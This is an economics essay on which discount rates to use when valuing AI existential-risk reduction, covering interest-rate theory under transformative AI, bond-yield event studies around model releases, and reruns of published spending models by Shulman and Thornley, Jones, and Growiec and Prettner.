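Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but considered climate change more worrying, partly on intuition. He proposed judging such risks by how well past data and theory can bound the worst case. They do so fairly well for asteroids, whose orbits and past collisions are known, but badly for AI more capable than any that has existed, so by that test AI belongs with climate change. However, his argument adds little for someone who already thinks an AI catastrophe has a probability of several per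 cent this century, because an ordinary expected-value calculation will give such a risk plenty of weight.

### Lives that become more valuable as incomes rise

A bond pays the same sum however rich its owner has become. The amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death, by contrast, tends to rise with their income. The *income elasticity* of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when incomes rise by 1%. If incomes keep growing, that rise offsets part of the discount rate:

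net rate on lives = discount rate − income elasticity × growth

With growth of 1.5% a year and an elasticity of 1, the UK bond estimate of 1.7% becomes a net rate of 0.2%, and the US estimate of 2.2% becomes 0.7%.

HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance implies an elasticity of 1, because with growth of 2%, leaving out the 2% wealth effect for health and life is equivalent to letting their value rise in line with incomes. The table shows how other elasticities would change the result, with growth of 1.5%. The last two columns compare the present value of preventing a death a hundred years from now with the value of preventing one today.

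| Income elasticity | Net rate, UK estimate | Net rate, US estimate | Value of a life in year 100, UK | Value, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 19% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.95% | 1.45% | 39% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 82% | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.55% | −0.05% | 172% | 105% |

Changing the elasticity from 0 to 1 affects the net rate much more than choosing between the UK and US estimates. The net rate also depends on the growth rate. US consumption grew by about 2% a year over the last century, according to Dietz and colleagues, and at that pace the US net rate would be 0.2%.

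If the VSL grows with incomes, the benefit of the $500 million programme against a catastrophe a hundred years away rises from $219 million to $969 million at the UK estimate, and from $134 million to $594 million at the US one. The programme now passes the test at both estimates, whereas before it failed at every rate at that distance. At the official 3% rate, it passes if the catastrophe is thirty years away ($760 million) but still fails at a hundred years ($272 million). At 7%, it fails at both distances.

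Low net rates also avoid strange comparisons between generations. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) points out that discounting lives at 5% a year makes Christopher Columbus count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. At 0.2%, someone who lived 500 years ago counts for fewer than three people alive today, and at 0.7%, for about 33.

But rising VSLs bring back the problem of risk. If the VSL moves one for one with income, the value of saving lives has a β of 1, and the formula from Dietz and colleagues adds a risk premium to the discount rate. At the UK estimate, the net discount rate on lives would rise from 0.2% to 5.0% with the market premium of 4.8 points, or to 0.4% with the theoretical premium of 0.2 points.

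The smaller adjustment makes more sense for lives, because saving a life, unlike gaining an extra dollar, does as much good in a boom as in a slump. In the model Dietz and colleagues use, if θ and the income elasticity are both 1, the terms for growth and risk cancel, and the net rate on lives equals pure time preference. HM Treasury sets that preference at 0.5%, within the bond estimates' range of 0.2% to 0.7%.

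## What the prospect of AI does to interest rates

Those net rates assume that incomes keep growing by 1.5% to 2% a year. *Transformative AI*, meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work, could make growth many times faster, or it could kill everyone. Savers who take either possibility seriously should lend and borrow differently now, so interest rates could move long before the technology arrives. The records behind the bond estimates of 1.7% and 2.2% stop in 2012, when probably few investors were thinking about such AI. A standard formula gives a real rate of 31% for an AI growth explosion, which is about six standard deviations above the US average in the model fitted to those records.

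### Growth, extinction and disasters that people survive

To include catastrophe in the Ramsey rule, one can add a term for the hazard rate h:

safe real rate = pure time preference + θ × growth + h × (1 − m)

Here m is the good an extra pound does after the catastrophe, divided by the good it does before. The pound counts as doing no good for anyone who has died, so m is zero for extinction and the interest rate rises by the full hazard rate. A saver who sees a 1% chance each year that nobody will be left to spend the money wants about one extra percentage point of interest.

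Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expected explosive growth and expected extinction both raise real rates. If people expect to be far richer in twenty years, an extra pound will do them little good then, so they would rather spend or borrow now. If they expect to be dead, savings are no use to them. Either way they save less, and borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. The effect should appear in bonds that mature after the expected change, and much less in shorter ones.

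With pure time preference of 1%, growth of 1% and a θ of 1, Chow and colleagues get a rate of 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. The other rows of the table add a hazard to the same baseline assumptions.

| What savers expect | m | Safe real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 1% and no catastrophe | – | 2% |
| Growth of 30% | – | 31% |
| Growth of 1%, with a 1% yearly chance of extinction | 0 | 3% |
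| Growth of 1%, with a 1% yearly chance that everyone's consumption halves | 2 | 1% |
| Growth of 1%, with a 1% yearly chance that half the population dies and survivors' consumption halves | 1 | 2% |

Fear of a disaster that people survive lowers the rate, for the same reason as the precautionary term in the Ramsey rule. The economist Robert Barro used this effect to help explain the equity premium puzzle. With a θ of 2 instead of 1, an extra pound would do four times as much good after consumption halved, and the same 1% chance would lower the rate by three points. This assumes that the government keeps paying its debts, because its bonds would offer no protection if it defaulted in the disaster.

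In the table's last row, the two effects cancel exactly. Half the savers would be dead and have no use for the money, while the survivors would value it twice as much. Bond yields could therefore be the same whether or not investors feared a catastrophe of this kind.

Even a substantial chance of extinction or explosive growth has a limited effect on long yields. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that, before a thirty-year bond matures, humanity will have died out or become so rich that an extra pound hardly matters. The payment then has value only in the other 80% of futures, so the bond's price falls by 20% and its yield rises from 2% to only about 2.8%. With a 50% chance, the yield would be 4.4%, still far below 31%. As in Weitzman's averaging of discount factors, the futures with low rates dominate. Over a hundred years, a 50% chance would raise the UK estimate from 1.7% to 2.4%.

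### Evidence from growth forecasts and life expectancy

The theory holds only if real rates rise with expected growth, and economists have disputed whether they do. Chow and colleagues tested this with two sets of data. One uses yields on inflation-linked bonds. The other subtracts professional inflation forecasts from ordinary ten-year yields, using surveys that cover 89 countries over about thirty years. They corrected both for default risk, using the price of insurance against a government's default.

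For each point that forecasters added to their ten-year growth forecasts, real yields rose 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point. The 31% calculation uses a stronger, one-for-one link. At half a point each, 29 extra points of growth would raise rates by 14.5 points. But the sample contains nothing like a growth explosion, because the researchers dropped cases where a growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in expected growth explain no more than a tenth of the movement in real rates. A test based on patent announcements, which might have shown that growth expectations cause higher rates, was still in progress in the 2023 version.

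Earlier studies mostly found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to poor measures of expected inflation and partly to default risk, which they suspect caused the sharp rise in measured real rates during the Napoleonic wars. Short-term rates can also mislead, because growth slows when a central bank raises rates, and the two then move in opposite directions for a few years.

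There is also some evidence that people who expect to die sooner save less. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there began to save more and spend more on education. In the US, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these are risks to individuals, who may still save for their children. The evidence is thinner for dangers that a whole society shares. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, saving tended to be lower where more people feared nuclear war, but that is only a correlation, and many people would survive most nuclear wars.

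Chow and colleagues list several ways in which explosive growth could leave rates unchanged. If people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, growth that lifts everyone equally leaves an extra pound as desirable as before. The same is true if AI keeps inventing new things that rich people want to buy, a possibility the economist Philip Trammell has raised. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Fear of extinction would still raise rates in these cases. Greater uncertainty about growth, however, could lower them through the precautionary term.

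In *AGI and the EMH*, an early 2023 post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues used the argument to forecast AI. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In autumn 2021, the UK had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Such low yields were good evidence that investors did not consider a drastic change nearly certain, but weaker evidence that they did not see a one-in-five chance of it. A chance that size adds less than a percentage point to a thirty-year yield, and fear of a survivable disaster could offset the increase.

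Yields have risen since then, and the ten-year US real yield is about one percentage point higher than a year ago. If AI caused all of that rise, the perceived chance of extinction or unlimited wealth within ten years would have gone up by about nine percentage points, but nobody has shown that it did. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

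### A race for wealth before AI arrives

Expected growth may not be the only thing that pushes rates up. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI replaces all human labour and raises productivity growth to 30% a year. The wages workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share of that control depends on how much capital it owns when the technology arrives. People therefore have a reason to build up capital beforehand, besides what it produces.

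Lenders give up that advantage, because only capital counts towards a household's share. They want compensation, so interest rates rise. Maresca calculated rates for two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In the table, "competition" means that control of AI is proportional to wealth.

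| Beliefs about arrival | Competition for wealth | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Without competition, expected growth raises the thirty-year rate but barely changes the one-year rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. Competition raises both rates. Making the competition closer to winner-take-all raises them only a little further. The highest one-year rate in Maresca's results is 18.5%.

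These figures are far above any bond yield today, and they depend on behaviour that is hard to believe. Households in the model start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca calls extreme. The households are also identical, so they all save more and none becomes richer relative to the others.

A government would have no good reason to discount public benefits at 16% even if the model were right. Most of that rate is a reward for getting ahead of other households, which all households can't do at once. In the model, the extra saving lowers what capital produces while interest rates stay high. This is an unusually clear case of the gap between private and social returns that Greaves warns about.

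A year later Maresca reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different model. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. People in the model own different assets, and AI moves wealth towards those who hold risky ones. Those who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy booms, so they save more and accept a lower yield.

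### What bonds did when AI companies released new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked directly for the market's reaction to AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors learned something about the future of AI from a release, long-term yields should have moved around that date, even on government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI companies.

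Yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline usually began ten to fifteen trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers often had early access, and lasted for about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so real rates moved as well as expected inflation. Because many releases came close together, especially in 2025, Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that adds up the effects of overlapping releases instead of simple averages.

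Thirty dates is a small sample, and much else happened in those three years. To test whether chance could explain the fall, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same. They measured changes from fifteen days before each date to fifteen days after, and allowed for having tested many bonds at once. Random dates gave an equally extreme result about 4% of the time, or 13% with a window of thirty days on each side. They also kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield data forwards and backwards, which gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one. The evidence that yields fell is therefore reasonably good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

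The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). Yields fell around the 17 releases, and random dates matched that result less than 1% of the time in the shorter window. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Dropping any single release made little difference, which matters because Anthropic and OpenAI both released models four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023.

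If faster AI progress lowered yields, it is odd that slower progress did not raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases weren't really news of slower progress. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the paper's first version, covered only 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek as a fifth lab. It averaged across 15 release events and found a slightly larger fall of just over 0.12 points. At the time, Andrews and Farboodi thought new models might have made investors more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. In the 2026 version, they add the split by forecasts and no longer favour one explanation.

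*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) showed that the result depends heavily on which models are included. Nearly all the models in the first version were *closed*, meaning the company keeps the trained system to itself. Björkegren added *open* models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open. Thirty-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open ones. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

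The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall, because it was harder to distinguish from chance in several checks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also moved less, falling by 0.07 to 0.10 points and rising by 0.07 to 0.09 points, so part of the difference reflects expected inflation. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

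The two papers also disagree about why yields move. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back, or between stronger and weaker models. If investors were reacting mainly to the speed of AI progress, the forecast change and the model's strength should matter more than whether people can download the model. Open models might lead more firms to borrow for their own AI projects, which would raise rates. But with so few releases, some other difference between the release dates of open and closed models could be responsible.

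### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with a θ of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of annual growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability.

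Both totals are hard to accept. Investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would now expect only about 0.5%. Or they would have started by believing there was at least a 2.9% chance each year (nearly 60% over thirty years) that money would stop mattering, and then lowered that estimate to almost zero while AI was improving quickly.

The price changes also rule out a change in the chance of extreme outcomes as the only cause. If money stops mattering, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day both become worthless, so a change in the chance of such outcomes should move their prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones around the releases, at least for maturities of nine years or longer.

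Maresca's second model avoids these problems because the people who buy safe bonds can expect to lose from AI even while total output grows. Chen's example of a household that loses a quarter of its consumption in an AI boom is similar, although investors there protect themselves with AI shares. A risk of extinction makes such protection less valuable, because no asset helps if everyone dies.

The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests another reason for low rates, which is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier and they save a larger share of what they gain. The extra savings push interest rates down even if nobody expects to become poorer.

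Howard Kung and colleagues propose that AI makes US government debt safer because faster growth would bring in more tax. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

The fall may also reflect a lower premium for holding long bonds more than lower expected interest rates. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, an analysis by the investment company PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long yields around AI releases to that premium. Most of the 1.7% and 2.2% in the historical estimates is a premium for risk. If AI makes investors more eager to hold safe long bonds, a premium estimated from the last century will be too high.

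AI investment puts upward pressure on yields because AI companies need enormous sums for chips, data centres and power, and compete with other borrowers for savings. In a newspaper column, Cowen suggests that human-level AI could raise investment by 5% or more of US output within a fairly short period, while saving would probably not keep up. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper in which Wachter and Wachter infer from technology companies' spending that the companies expect high but very uncertain growth. A steady rise in borrowing could push yields up over several years even if each new model lowered them for a few weeks, so the event studies do not show which way yields will move in the long term.

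A separate argument concerns the short-term rates that central banks set. Officials including the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have said that AI justifies cutting these rates now because it will raise productivity and reduce inflation. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, does not dispute that AI could reduce production costs, but he rejects the conclusion. Neither argument is much help in choosing the real rate for a benefit thirty years away.

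### Counting the same danger twice

If bond yields already include the risk of an AI catastrophe, using them to value AI safety can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% a year for the next twenty years. Humanity then has an 82% chance of surviving the period, and a safety programme that halves the yearly risk raises this to 90%. If the world in year 20 contains something worth $1 billion as long as anyone is alive to enjoy it, the programme increases its expected value by $87 million.

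If savers would want 1.7% a year with no risk of extinction, the $87 million is worth $62 million today. But if investors also believe in the 1% hazard, safe bonds will yield about 2.7%. An analyst who discounts the $87 million at that yield gets only $51 million. This counts the chance of extinction twice, once in the expected benefit and again in the discount rate. A programme that cost $55 million would wrongly fail the cost-benefit test.

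If the hazard stays at 1% a year, the error makes the value 18% too low after twenty years and 63% too low after a hundred. With the hazard of roughly 0.19% a year implied by Ord's estimates, the value would be about 17% too low after a hundred years.

An analyst who leaves survival out of the benefits and relies on the yield alone would discount the same $1 billion at the same 2.7%, with or without the programme, and conclude that halving the risk of extinction was worth nothing. To get the right answer this way, the analyst has to value the programme using the lower yield that would apply if it went ahead, about 2.2%. The two present values then differ by $62 million again. But nobody can look up that lower yield, because observed yields reflect only the world as investors now see it.

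It is simpler to count survival in the benefits and remove the hazard from the discount rate, but this requires knowing how much hazard the yield contains. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi show that extinction and unlimited wealth affect bond prices identically in their model, because an extra dollar is useless in both. An analyst therefore can't recover the probability of extinction from yields alone. Subtracting one's own estimate is also unsafe, because investors may not have priced in the same hazard. At today's ten-year US real yield of 2.9%, someone who believes in a 1% hazard should use about 1.9% if investors agree and 2.9% if they have ignored the danger.

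A yield that is high because investors expect rapid growth needs a different correction. At a rate of 31%, $1 in ten years is worth less than 7 cents today. But if incomes grow by 30% a year and the VSL grows at the same rate, preventing a death in ten years is still worth about 93% as much as preventing one now. Discounting a fixed VSL at 31% would make safety work look almost worthless because it would leave out the growth in what people would pay to reduce their risk of death.

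Historical yields have an advantage over current ones because lenders before 2012 are unlikely to have demanded much extra interest on account of AI, though they may have worried about nuclear war. An analyst can therefore apply 1.7% or 2.2% to benefits already adjusted for the chance of an AI catastrophe, with little risk of counting that chance twice. Those rates describe how people value money now against money later in futures where growth stays roughly normal, so the analyst has to model explosive growth separately.

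## How the rate enters published calculations of AI risk spending

Several researchers have calculated how much it is worth paying to make a catastrophe from AI less likely, and each calculation discounts something different. Shulman and Thornley discount a sum of money ten years away. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, discounts the wellbeing of people who survive the next decade, and Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, discount wellbeing in all future years. None of them reports results at the bond estimates of 1.7% and 2.2%, but their formulas are simple enough to run again with other rates. Results marked "rerun" are such recalculations, not the researchers' own.

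### A package costing $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should pay for a ten-year package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying if one happened.

They assume that the package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, or one in 1,800. Across 330 million people, that averts 181,500 deaths in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for the VSL:

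value today = 181,500 × $7 million / (1 + r)^10

Without discounting, this comes to $1.27 trillion. At 7% it comes to $646 billion, still well above the package's cost of at most $400 billion.

| Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point cut in risk | Smallest cut worth $400 billion (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.27 trillion | 0.031 points |
| 1.7% (rerun) | $1.07 trillion | 0.037 points |
| 2.2% (rerun) | $1.02 trillion | 0.039 points |
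| 3% (rerun) | $0.95 trillion | 0.042 points |
| 7% | $0.65 trillion | 0.062 points |

Replacing 7% with either bond rate raises the value of the package by about 60%, and the package still passes the cost-benefit test. It would fail only if the rate reached about 12%. Even that calculation understates the package's value, because the formula puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. If the benefits arrived evenly over the ten years, they would be worth about $890 billion at 7%.

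Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure and a VSL of $11.8 million, the package is worth about $8 trillion at a 3% discount rate, over twenty times its cost, and the break-even rate rises to 39%.

The cut in risk is the least well-supported number in this calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They do not derive the figure from evidence about particular measures. If the true cut is 0.05 percentage points, the package passes at a discount rate of 3% or at either bond rate, but fails at 7%. If it is 0.02 points, the package fails even without discounting.

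The discount rate decides the result in one of the paper's own examples. The paper describes a programme that costs $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut in risk, and calls it too expensive for the US alone on its conservative figures. At a rate of 2.2%, the programme would be worth $1.02 trillion, slightly more than it costs.

The discount rate also matters more if one values years of life instead of whole lives. Health economists often count *quality-adjusted life years*, each equal to one year in full health. At $100,000 per year of life, Shulman and Thornley find that the package is worth at least $412 billion at a 7% rate, barely more than it costs. But they discount only for the ten years before the catastrophe. The years that Americans would lose after it, about 43 per person, get no further discount. If everyone had exactly 43 years left and each of those years were discounted too,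 the package would be worth more than it costs at the bond rates (roughly $480 billion at 1.7% and $420 billion at 2.2%) but less than it costs at the official US rates (roughly $340 billion at 3% and $130 billion at 7%). The VSL avoids this problem because it already reflects how much people discount their later years.

The package might pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI work achieved nothing, so the result is weak evidence about AI safety spending in particular. The costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise add up to $319.6 billion. Almost $300 billion of that is for biological threats, including $122 billion for a network that would monitor water for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, about 3% of the total.

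On its own, $10 billion of AI work would need to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000 to pass a cost-benefit test at a 7% discount rate, or by one in 102,000 at 2.2%. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century implies about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. The spending would therefore have to remove roughly 0.15% of the decade's AI risk at the 7% rate, or 0.09% at 2.2%. Both thresholds are low, but nobody has measured how much risk a given safety budget removes.

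### Jones's spending condition

Jones instead asks how much of its income a country should spend on reducing AI risk. In the model, one typical person gives up some consumption during a dangerous ten-year period to fund safety work. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or people live out the rest of their lives. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it does no more good than another dollar of consumption.

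To make this precise, Jones needs to know how spending affects the risk. Let s be the share of income spent each year. The probability of extinction is

p(s) = p₀ × (1 − f + f × e^(−as))

where p₀ is the risk with no spending (1% in the baseline), f is the share of it that money can remove (half), and a measures how well the money works. Jones assumes that one full year of GDP, spread over the decade, would remove half of the removable risk, which makes a about 6.93. A whole year's output would thus lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%, hardly an optimistic assumption.

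The best share s then satisfies

a × f × p₀ × e^(−as) × D × V = 1 / (1 − s)²

The left side is the gain from a little more spending, which is the extra chance of survival times the discounted value of the life that survival makes possible. V is that value, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Ten years later the person has 30 years left instead of 40, so V falls to 135. D is the discount factor for the ten years, 0.99^10 or 0.904. The right side is the value of an extra dollar of consumption, which rises as spending leaves less to consume. (Jones sets θ at 2, hence the square.)

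With no spending, the left side is 4.23 and the right side is 1, so the first dollar spent on safety does over four times as much good as a dollar of consumption. Jones's baseline answer is an s of 15.8%, where both sides equal 1.41.

The discount rate affects the calculation only through D. The table shows results at different rates, with everything else held fixed, for the baseline, for half the baseline risk, and for a danger twenty years away.

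| Yearly discount rate | Baseline | Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | Danger in 20 years instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Jones) | 15.8% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| 1.7% (rerun) | 15.1% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| 2.2% (rerun) | 14.6% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| 3% (rerun) | 13.7% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| 7% (rerun) | 9.6% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

In the baseline, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% lowers the calculated spending by about two percentage points of GDP, while halving the risk lowers it by more than seven. Because the calculation multiplies the risk (p₀), the discount factor (D) and the value of life (V), cutting any of them by the same proportion has the same effect. The rate would have to rise from 1% to 8.3% to match the effect of halving the risk, and expert estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

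The discount rate matters more when spending is barely worthwhile. At half the baseline risk, optimal spending at a 7% rate is a quarter of what it is at 1.7%. At a quarter of the baseline risk, optimal spending is 0.6% of GDP with Jones's own factor and zero at either bond rate, because at those rates even the first dollar does less good than a dollar of consumption. In the baseline case, optimal spending falls to zero only at a rate of about 17%.

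Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mainly those where the risk was very small or safety work hardly helped. All of these runs used the same yearly factor of 0.99, so differences in the rate did not cause the zeros. When the maximum risk was 10% instead of 2%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

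Using a bond rate in this model is only an illustration, because Jones's factor discounts wellbeing, while a bond yield discounts money. Jones's factor can also include other threats to survival, such as nuclear war, which a safe bond's yield doesn't measure. The reruns are exact in the special case where the VSL of a person with 30 years left to live is still $7.5 million ten years from now. If the VSL rises with incomes, the reruns understate how much is worth spending.

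Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, so 15.8% is best read as a share of consumption rather than GDP. The model treats the two as equal, but US GDP per person is about $85,000 and consumption is $56,000, so 15.8% of consumption would be about 10% of GDP. This correction is larger than the effect of any discount rate up to 3%.

Jones seems to put little weight on the exact figure. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. The baseline answer at 7% is nearly thirty times that share. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school.

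### How much extinction risk to accept for faster growth

Jones takes the arrival of powerful AI as given. Growiec and Prettner let a planner refuse it. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is some chance that the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once. The planner adds up wellbeing over all future years, discounted at a rate of pure time preference, and counts extinction as zero from then on. The two options are equally good when

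tolerable risk = 1 − (total wellbeing without AI / total wellbeing with safe AI)

Growiec and Prettner also consider a case where extinction is certain but delayed, and calculate how many years of rapid growth humanity would need first for the bargain to be worth taking. The table gives both results for 30% growth. Their preferred value of θ is 1.5.

| Time preference | Tolerable immediate risk, θ = 1.5 | θ = 1 | Earliest acceptable extinction, θ = 1.5 | θ = 1 |
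|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 88% | 3,567 years | 267 years |
| 1% | 0.22% | 69% | 613 years | 85 years |
| 1.7% (rerun) | 0.26% | 59% | 351 years | 61 years |
| 2.2% (rerun) | 0.27% | 53% | 269 years | 51 years |
| 3% | 0.28% | 45% | 196 years | 42 years |
| 5% | 0.28% | 34% | 118 years | 30 years |

(One sentence in the paper gives the tolerable risk at 3% as 0.0028%, but the paper's table and its later discussion both give 0.28%.)

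The date of an acceptable extinction depends heavily on time preference, as expected for an event centuries away. The tolerable immediate risk changes little once time preference is above 1%. Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher immediate risk, which is surprising. Their figures support this when θ is 1, but when θ is 1.5, the most patient planner accepts the least risk.

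When θ is above 1, patience favours caution because wellbeing has a ceiling. Slower growth would also approach that ceiling eventually, so AI mostly brings the gains sooner. The loss from extinction is permanent, so a patient planner gives it more weight. When θ is 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, the gains from faster growth keep increasing, and patience favours taking the risk.

Changing θ from 1.5 to 1 multiplies the tolerable risk by about 160 at a time preference of 3%, and by more than a thousand at 0.2%. Changing the discount rate within the table's range has no comparably large effect.

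The model's assumption about how far today's consumption exceeds subsistence is less visible but matters nearly as much. Life is worth nothing at subsistence, which counts as one unit of consumption. The published results fit a starting level of about 47,000 units, which is roughly today's yearly consumption in dollars if subsistence is set at one dollar. When θ is 1.5, people today then already have more than 99% of the maximum utility, so growth can add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones's VSL of $10 million for 40 remaining years implies about 4.5 times.

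Lowering the starting level until a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption raises the tolerable immediate risk at a 3% discount rate from 0.28% to about 20%. At the bond rates, the tolerable risk is then 18% to 19%. So the original tolerable risks are very small because the calculation values life far more highly than people's own choices imply, and using a bond yield would do almost nothing to correct that.

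Bond yields do not fit the model neatly, because its rate is pure time preference. With θ at 1.5 and growth of 1.75%, a bond yield of 2.2% implies a time preference of −0.4%. Total wellbeing is then infinite with or without AI, so the two cases cannot be compared. The reruns in the table avoid this only by treating the whole yield as time preference.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if AI were coming anyway. Here they set θ to 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, at a time preference of 3%, and 81% at 5%. The reruns give 91% at 2.2% and 94% at 1.7%. The rate matters much more when extinction is certain but comes a hundred years after AI takes over. To prevent that, the planner would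 give up 92% of consumption at 3%, only 27% at 5%, and over 99% at either bond rate.

These calculations assume a planner who treats humanity as if it were one very long life. Actual people will die of other causes anyway, so they may accept more risk from AI that could extend their lives. Jones's slides summarise an earlier model in which someone with a θ of 2 or 3 would accept an extinction risk of at most about 2% in return for 10% growth. If AI also halved the death rate from other causes, even someone with a θ of 3 would accept a 25% risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) likewise considers only people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The differences between these results therefore depend more on whose survival counts, and for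 how long, than on the discount rate.

### Objections to adding up statistical lives

Jones's calculation, like Shulman and Thornley's, treats human extinction as a large number of individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), commenting on Jones's paper in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether societies value extinction that way and uses asteroids as a test case. Like an AI catastrophe, an asteroid strike could kill everyone, and no country can buy protection for itself alone.

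Chevalier estimates the yearly chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the US, or to a substantial part of it, at about 2.4 in a million. NASA's planetary defence work since 2015 may have halved that. If so, it reduced the risk over ten years by 12 in a million, which for 340 million Americans is about 4,100 expected deaths averted. The work cost roughly $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per expected death averted, a tenth of the $7.5 million value of life in Jones's model for someone with 30 years left.

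If the lower VSL of $0.75 million were right, it would overturn both calculations whatever the discount rate. Even without discounting, Jones's equation would give zero spending, and Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth $136 billion, about a third of its cost. For the package to be worth its cost, the VSL would have to be at least $2.6 million at a discount rate of 1.7%, $2.7 million at 2.2% and $4.3 million at 7%.

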